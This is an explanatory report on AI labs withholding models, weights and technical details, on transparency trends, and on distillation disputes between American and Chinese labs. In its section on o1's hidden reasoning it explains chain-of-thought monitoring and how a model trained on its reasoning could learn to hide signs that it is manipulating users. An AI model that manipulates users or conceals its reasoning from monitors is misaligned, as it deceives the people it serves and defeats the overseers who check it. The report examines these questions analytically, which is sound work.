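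The team gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations with it at a conference. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer were frustrated that the public still couldn't use it, and left that year to found Character, which released chatbots to the public in 2022. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company dropped the plan when his claims caused controversy among the staff. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow exercises through an app.

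Google also had its reputation and its search advertising to protect. Gizmodo reports that after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told employees that mistakes could hurt Google more than they would hurt a small start-up. A company that fears embarrassment has a reason to make its chatbot safer, but it may rush a release once falling behind looks worse.

That seems to have happened in December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Three months later, Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA's technology, to the public as an "experiment". Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably cause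 serious injury or death. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a product might be ready to launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85%, but would need 100% for child safety. She later overruled her reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards.

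The report relies heavily on people who disliked the decision, and some of their colleagues thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Google told the *Journal* that it often reassessed its conditions for release, and that the excitement about such tools made it want testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. By Google's own account, competition changed how good a chatbot had to be before others could use it.

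Google also withheld its image generators Imagen, announced in May 2022, and Parti, announced a month later. Google Research said it was not releasing Imagen's code or a public demo because of possible misuse. The model had also learned from unfiltered web data, which created a risk of harmful stereotypes, as 9to5Google (2022) reported. With Parti, Google warned of deepfakes and misinformation and decided not to release the models, code or data "without further safeguards in place", as quoted by 9to5Google.

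Google said it would look for a way to let outsiders audit Imagen without unrestricted access. In May 2023 it began offering Imagen to business customers through its cloud service, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Parti did not become a public product. Google had withheld the Imagen model but published its design, and by the time it offered Imagen to customers, Stability AI had released the weights of DeepFloyd IF, an image generator that closely follows that design.

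### Voice models

Developers gave a more specific reason for withholding models that imitate voices. A short recording may be enough to make a convincing copy of someone's voice, which can then deceive that person's family or bank.

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could copy a voice from two seconds of audio. Meta withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse, but published a paper, some samples and a description of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Later that year it let the public try a successor, Audiobox, on a demonstration page that added an inaudible watermark to the output.

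In March 2024, OpenAI presented Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI gave access only to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent. The company was already using the same model for the preset voices in ChatGPT, so it withheld only the ability to copy new voices. It said it hoped to start a discussion about how society could adapt, and suggested that banks stop using voices to identify customers. A year later, it had still not released the tool widely.

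In June 2024 Microsoft researchers claimed that their VALL-E 2 model matched humans on standard tests of speech generation. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it in a product, citing the danger of people using it to impersonate others or fool voice identification.

The danger was real, but anyone could already buy a similar tool. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service in January 2023, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. The company responded by limiting the feature to paying customers. A year later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs. The larger companies' restraint kept their models out of such schemes and protected their reputations,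 but it probably did little to stop voice fraud.

### The Claude model of 2022

In 2022, Anthropic withheld a chatbot because it was more concerned about how other developers would react to the model than about what users would do with it.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company generally did not publish work that makes AI more capable, and was wary of demonstrating new abilities, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the decision not to release Claude to that summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

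OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which by Perrigo's account was about three months after that decision. With the race already under way, Anthropic had little to gain by waiting longer, and it released Claude in March 2023. It said then that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. NDTV reports that Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that "probably the world gained a few months" but that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

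Withholding Claude probably delayed the race by no more than about three months, the time between Anthropic's decision and the start of the race. Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were, so Anthropic could avoid giving its closest rivals a successful public product to chase, but could not keep the basic discovery from them. Whether the extra months made anyone safer depends on how people used them. In December 2022 Anthropic published a new training method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, but it might have done that work anyway.

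Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by acting selfishly, though both would be better off cooperating. One company's restraint lasts only until another with a similar model launches. He told Perrigo that withholding Claude was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

Perrigo estimates that holding the product back cost Anthropic billions of dollars. He also reports that many people in AI safety saw the decision as proof that the company put safety before money, so Anthropic also benefited somewhat. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and its chief executive, and the company explained the decision publicly only after ChatGPT had succeeded. Still, a young company with about 50 employees had obvious reasons to launch such a strong product, and it is hard to see a commercial motive for waiting.

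### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first let no more than 400 people use it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, these included 200 employees and 165 friends of the company, but only ten artists and a few researchers. OpenAI said that with so few users, people could review the images and study possible misuse, and it cited Shevlane's work on structured access. But a group made up mostly of staff and friends was unlikely to show how hostile strangers would use the system.

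In May 2022, OpenAI promised to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the DALL·E 2 waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). It sped up admissions in July by opening a paid trial that eventually brought in more than a million users.

On 22 August Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion. Anyone with a good gaming computer could run the model, so people no longer had to wait for OpenAI's approval to make realistic images. The company's founder put the cost of training at about $600,000, which helps to explain why DALL-E 2 had a downloadable rival within months while GPT-3 had gone two years without an equal.

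OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the change to what it had learned from users and to stronger filters against sexual and violent images, and does not mention Stable Diffusion. The timing suggests that competition mattered too, but competition can't be the whole explanation, because the large expansion in July came before Stability AI's release.

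OpenAI stopped limiting who could use DALL-E 2 but still banned violent, sexual and political images. The ban could prevent DALL-E 2 from producing such images, but someone who wanted them could now use Stable Diffusion with its filter switched off.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA even faster. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and companies could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. Meta said it chose these terms to prevent misuse. Unlike OpenAI, it was willing to let outsiders examine and retrain the model itself, if it knew who they were.

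On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Shevlane had warned about this weakness of gated downloads the year before. Meta asked websites to remove copies and kept accepting applications from researchers.

The leak mattered because LLaMA was strong and small. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most of the company's tests. Within days, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University, who had the weights with Meta's permission, then spent less than $600 training that version to follow instructions and published their method. Less than three years after OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API, people could run a roughly comparable model at home without anyone reviewing how they used it.

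In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed LLaMA's risks. They said that LLaMA would write a message from a fraudster posing as someone's son in need of money, whereas ChatGPT refused. This shows that LLaMA had fewer safeguards, but such a message is easy to write without an AI, so the example is weak evidence of how much harm the leak added.

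Meta responded to the leak by releasing its next model more openly. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use the model commercially, though those with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta argued that wide release would make the model safer, because more people could find and fix its faults. It also had less to lose than OpenAI from publishing weights, since it earned its money from advertising and not from selling access to models. By 2026 it had become more selective about what it released.

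In July 2023 Meta released versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion, saying it had not had enough time to test that version for safety.

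## When and why did labs stop publishing how their models work?

With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI held back the models but published papers explaining how it had built them. In March 2023 it launched GPT-4 without explaining how it was built, and its main competitors soon became similarly secretive. The labs had both commercial and safety reasons, and OpenAI's chief scientist said at the time that the commercial ones mattered more. Several Chinese labs continued to publish detailed papers. In November 2026 OpenAI released some figures it had kept private, this time citing safety as a reason to publish.

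### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The company withheld the model's size, other details of its architecture and training method, the hardware, the amount of computing and the make-up of the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

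The GPT-4 Technical Report describes one technical success without giving details that would help others repeat it. Before training finished, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. It assumed that the loss L depends on the amount of computing C through the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b determine how quickly the rest shrinks. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the prediction was accurate. But it did not publish the values of a, b and c, and its graph showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not tell how much computing GPT-4 had needed.

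OpenAI did publish many test results and a long system card about the model's risks. It shared much of what Solaiman lists as material for analysing risk and withheld the material for replication. The training data falls partly into both categories, because outsiders need to know about it to work out where a model is likely to fail.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to Vincent the next day in The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many others wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm. He took a similar position a month later in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He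 said openness prevents the builders of AI from concentrating power, but it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future. He accepted that current models were not yet that capable.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said, "Flat out, we were wrong." This is hard to reconcile with his January 2016 email, in which he already expected the company to share less as AI advanced.

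Some critics mostly objected to OpenAI's name. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, suggested "ClosedAI" (Fortune, 2023), as Oren Etzioni had in 2020. Others had more practical complaints. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what was in its training data. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, thought OpenAI had every right to make the decision as a business, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about.

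Sutskever agreed that outside study of models would be useful, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. Jess Whittlestone, who had written about publication norms in 2019, thought OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good but worried about power becoming centralised. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role in decisions about secrecy. OpenAI had promised in its report to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific value, but it would choose those outsiders itself.

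Vincent also raised copyright as a possible reason, which OpenAI had not mentioned. A company that lists its training data gives authors and artists evidence for a lawsuit. Sutskever replied that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. This does not show that OpenAI was hiding any, but the legal risk was real. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

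Google followed OpenAI within two months. It had published the size and design of its PaLM language model in 2022, but withheld both from its PaLM 2 report in May 2023.

### Hidden reasoning in o1

In September 2024 OpenAI began withholding a new kind of information, the reasoning (or chain of thought) that its o1 model writes out before it answers. OpenAI published a few complete examples, but ChatGPT users saw only a summary written by a model. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, reports that developers who used o1 through the API paid for every token of the reasoning but did not get even the summary.

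*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) lists three considerations behind the decision not to show users the model's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It explains only the third in detail. If a model writes down its reasoning honestly, its developer can check for signs that, for example, the model is trying to manipulate the user. But if the developer trains the model to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules, the model may learn to leave out the parts that would reveal such behavior. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the chain of thought untrained, but it did not want to show users text that might break its rules.

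In July 2025, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor reasoning in this way. But this argument only supports leaving the reasoning untrained. A company could do that and still show the text to developers or independent researchers with a warning. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss open-weight models. Users can read the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI advised developers not to show it to the public.

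Competition better explains why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning even from paying developers. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison interpreted OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that it did not want rivals to train their own models on the reasoning it had invested in. He was unhappy with the policy because developers who can't see how a model handled a complicated request have trouble finding out what went wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

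Other companies initially showed users more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, showed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and weeks later OpenAI made its own summaries more detailed. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February but began summarising longer traces with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries the same month, which annoyed developers who had used it to debug their applications. In 2026 the main division is between open-weight reasoning models, whose full reasoning is visible to anyone who runs them, and the leading closed services, which generally show users a summary at most.

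### AlphaFold 3

The dispute over AlphaFold 3, a scientific tool, was unusual because scientists got part of what they asked for. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the code for the second version in 2021, and biologists worldwide used it. The third version also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code or the weights. They provided a free website for non-commercial use and pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a computer cannot run. The site at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not let users test new drug candidates.

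Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial work. This explanation was more candid than most, and it fits the restriction on drug candidates.

Within days, scientists were circulating an open letter to *Nature* that more than a thousand people eventually signed. The signatories argued that nobody could properly test the paper's claims or build on them without the code, and that the journal had broken its own rule requiring authors to make their code available. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's writers, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and said he had asked for the code but had not received it. The journal's editors replied in an editorial that they sometimes made exceptions, and that it was better for companies to publish research with some restrictions than not at all.

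On 13 May, Kohli announced that Google DeepMind would release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone may download the code, but only for non-commercial use. Academic researchers must apply for the weights, which Google grants at its discretion, and they may not use the model's predictions to train a competing one. By November, the pseudocode had helped others build similar systems. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery each released one before Google DeepMind released its code. About a week after that release, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which companies could use freely.

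The letter worked partly because the scientists could hold *Nature* to one of its own rules, and because Google DeepMind wanted the prestige of publishing there.

### Publication limits at Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about a stricter review, in which researchers had to convince several colleagues, and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. Former staff said the company was especially reluctant to publish ideas that rivals could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers introduced that design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 and its successors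 on it.

Google DeepMind confirmed to the newspaper that it was updating its publication policies, but said the changes would preserve its teams' ability to publish. It did not confirm the six-month delay or the reported reluctance to publish unflattering results. That reluctance, if the report is right, is the most troubling part, because withholding evidence of a model's weaknesses misleads the people who use it, whereas delaying a valuable idea protects an investment. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had warned in 2020 that companies might suppress such research and present this as caution.

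Meta had long been the most open of the large American companies. In October 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta now required additional review before members of FAIR, its research group, could publish. The site's unnamed sources said that this upset some staff and that Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and chief scientist, had talked of resigning. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company and pursue a different approach to AI. He did not mention the publication rules. Meta's public statements concerned models more than papers. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

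### Measuring the trend

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023, lets readers compare companies over time. Developers get one point for each of 100 items they disclose about their main model. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 items concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers collect the information, often from a report the company prepares for them, and give companies a chance to clarify their practices. A company can sometimes get a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it.

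| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These figures exaggerate the fall, because only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same between the last two editions and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article on the results in the Brazilian magazine Exame, also warns that the criteria changed.

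The list of companies changed too. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all scored badly, and some high scorers from 2024 were missing. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49. Even that small drop came largely from Meta and Mistral, while IBM and the business software company Writer improved substantially.

There are better signs of growing secrecy than the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously given. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero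 for basic information about their models, a category that includes size and architecture.

The index is a limited measure of technical secrecy because it also counts such things as usage policies and risk tests. In 2023, OpenAI came third out of ten with GPT-4, despite everything it had left out of its report. A company can therefore rank well by disclosing a good deal about how it manages a model, even if it reveals almost nothing about how it built it.

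### Detailed papers from Chinese labs

DeepSeek disclosed much about its own models that OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4. Its December 2024 paper on the V3 model gave the size (671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them used for each token), the design, the amount of training data and the computing time. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later, DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained R1 to reason, which OpenAI had only sketched for o1. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, also published long technical papers in 2025.

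DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company published its research in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage in such a fast-moving technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw the team as the lasting advantage, and publishing helped attract talented people. Bostrom had given much the same explanation in 2017 for why Western companies published. A lab that is trying to catch up also has fewer secrets to lose than the leader, so DeepSeek might publish less if it took the lead.

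These labs still withhold their training data, which helps to explain DeepSeek's low score on the index. This is common among developers of open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for a full account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included one.

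### OpenAI's figures of November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that gave a measure of how the company's models had improved since GPT-3.5. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the developer trains it to follow instructions or reason. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test document, so a lower number means better predictions. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical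 (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. In 2023 OpenAI had cited both safety and competition as reasons for secrecy, but this time it put safety ahead of competitive concerns and disclosed the figures.

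A rival can learn from a log-perplexity score how far OpenAI has got, but not how it got there. Pachocki did not reveal the size of the models, their training data or the computing they used. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, because the test text is OpenAI's own private code. Microsoft could because it had access to that code, and it reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief warned that labs' scores are not generally comparable.

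Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, praised the disclosure but pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from training models to reason, which the measure does not capture, as OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, but noted that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and that securities law might make it risky to release such a figure before mid-December.

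### Secrets that employees take with them

A company can withhold a paper more easily than it can retain its researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI lab. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain allows them within limits, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some departing staff out of work for up to a year.

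The law still protects trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before taking a job at OpenAI. But a court can deal with copied files more easily than with what someone remembers. A researcher who knows which training methods failed can save a new employer months of expensive experiments without taking any documents.

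Information also gets out without anyone changing jobs. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, the research firm SemiAnalysis published an estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters and a description of the design. OpenAI did not confirm the report. The release of o1 showed competitors that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, so DeepSeek could look for its own method, and it published one four months after o1's release.

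Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after the best closed ones. Secrecy about methods has evidently not kept the leading companies years ahead, though the gap might be shorter if they published everything. Staff moves can't explain all of the catching up, since rivals also learn from published papers and from the models' outputs. Departing employees can't carry datasets, weights or computing power in their heads, so a company can protect those for longer than its ideas.

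## How do labs keep rivals from using or copying their models?

A company that doesn't know how a rival built its model can still pay to use that model and train its own on the answers. The main American developers forbid this in their contracts, try to detect it, and sometimes refuse to serve a competitor at all. They have accused several Chinese companies of copying their models on a large scale, but have published little of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have each also acted against a coding company because of a takeover by a rival, and both later relented.

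### Terms against competing models

With some exceptions, OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from using outputs from OpenAI's models to develop AI models that compete with the company's products, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In earlier versions, the exceptions included models that only sort or classify data and that the customer doesn't sell.

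Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 were broader. They barred customers from using Claude to build any competing product or service, and gave training competing models as one example. On a strict reading, a company could break them by having Claude write the code for a rival chatbot, even if it never trained a model on Claude's answers. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API also banned developing competing models. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1 under a licence that expressly lets people train other models on its outputs.

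These terms are of doubtful value in court. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley pointed out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction for a breach. They thought courts might well refuse to enforce many of the terms. One difficulty is that American copyright law requires a human author, so a developer probably has no copyright in what its model writes and has to rely on the contract. The contract binds only people who agreed to it, not someone who finds ChatGPT's answers on a public website and trains a model on them.

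A lab that opens accounts under false names has still accepted the developer's terms of service. But closing the accounts is much easier than enforcing those terms, which requires the developer to prove who was behind the accounts and then collect damages, perhaps from a company in China.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a small model that can repair computer programs well. It collects 10,000 faulty programs and sends each one to a stronger model with a request to fix it and explain the fix. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that still fail, and trains its own model on the remaining pairs of requests and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens in the teacher's answers. The student becomes more likely to write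 what the teacher would have written, including for faulty programs it has never seen.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate and process them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples, as Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* reports in a summary of a Reuters investigation. Stanford researchers had also used distillation to teach Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. An OpenAI model wrote their 52,000 training examples, and they did not allow commercial use of the result, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

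Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade the student model's attempts, and the developer can then train the student to get higher grades. The teacher can also write new exercises. Distillers especially value the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is partly why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

Researchers disagree less about what a student model can learn this way than the public argument suggests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the small models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly copied its confident style. The models improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

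Later results were better for reasoning. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without a teacher. The Qwen model was already strong before this training, so it had a good deal of knowledge to build on.

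Distillation can put selected skills from a leading model into a smaller one that costs less to run, but it can't reproduce all of the leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (a Reuters report). It also doesn't give the new model's developer the original model's weights or training data.

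Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a student model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because the student learns from the examples it is given, and its developer has good reason to leave out the teacher's refusals. But the developer can add its own safeguards, so a lack of them is more the developer's choice than a result of distillation.

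### The accusations against Chinese labs

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither he nor OpenAI published that evidence.

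The accusers gave figures in 2026.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |
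| September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot AI | Related activity by more than 15,000 users, only partly attributed to them |

Anthropic said the three labs it named had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow ability.

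To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and sometimes checked with other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific enough to check against the records, but Anthropic published only a description of those records.

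DeepSeek is the most famous of the three accused labs, but it accounts for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. Its alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. They may have improved particular skills, but they can't explain how DeepSeek built a leading model. Anthropic nevertheless argued that rapid progress at Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this progress therefore doesn't show that US restrictions on chip exports have failed. Anthropic supports those restrictions, so the accusation also helps its case for them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry.

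The Reuters investigation provides evidence independent of the accusers. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Mediafax reports that in one paper from April 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. People who publish such work evidently don't consider it theft. The documents make the general claim of distillation much more credible, but they don't show that any lab ran the networks of fake accounts that Anthropic described.

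#### Government responses and denials

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, took up the complaint in a memo on 23 April 2026. He wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. The government planned to share information with the companies and help them coordinate their defences. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) notes that even Kratsios did not think the copies matched the originals' full capabilities. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

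In July, the week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios said on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to develop it (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the claim. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) says some people doubted the recent accusations because of the timeline and the limits of distillation, while others found evidence to support them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

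Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

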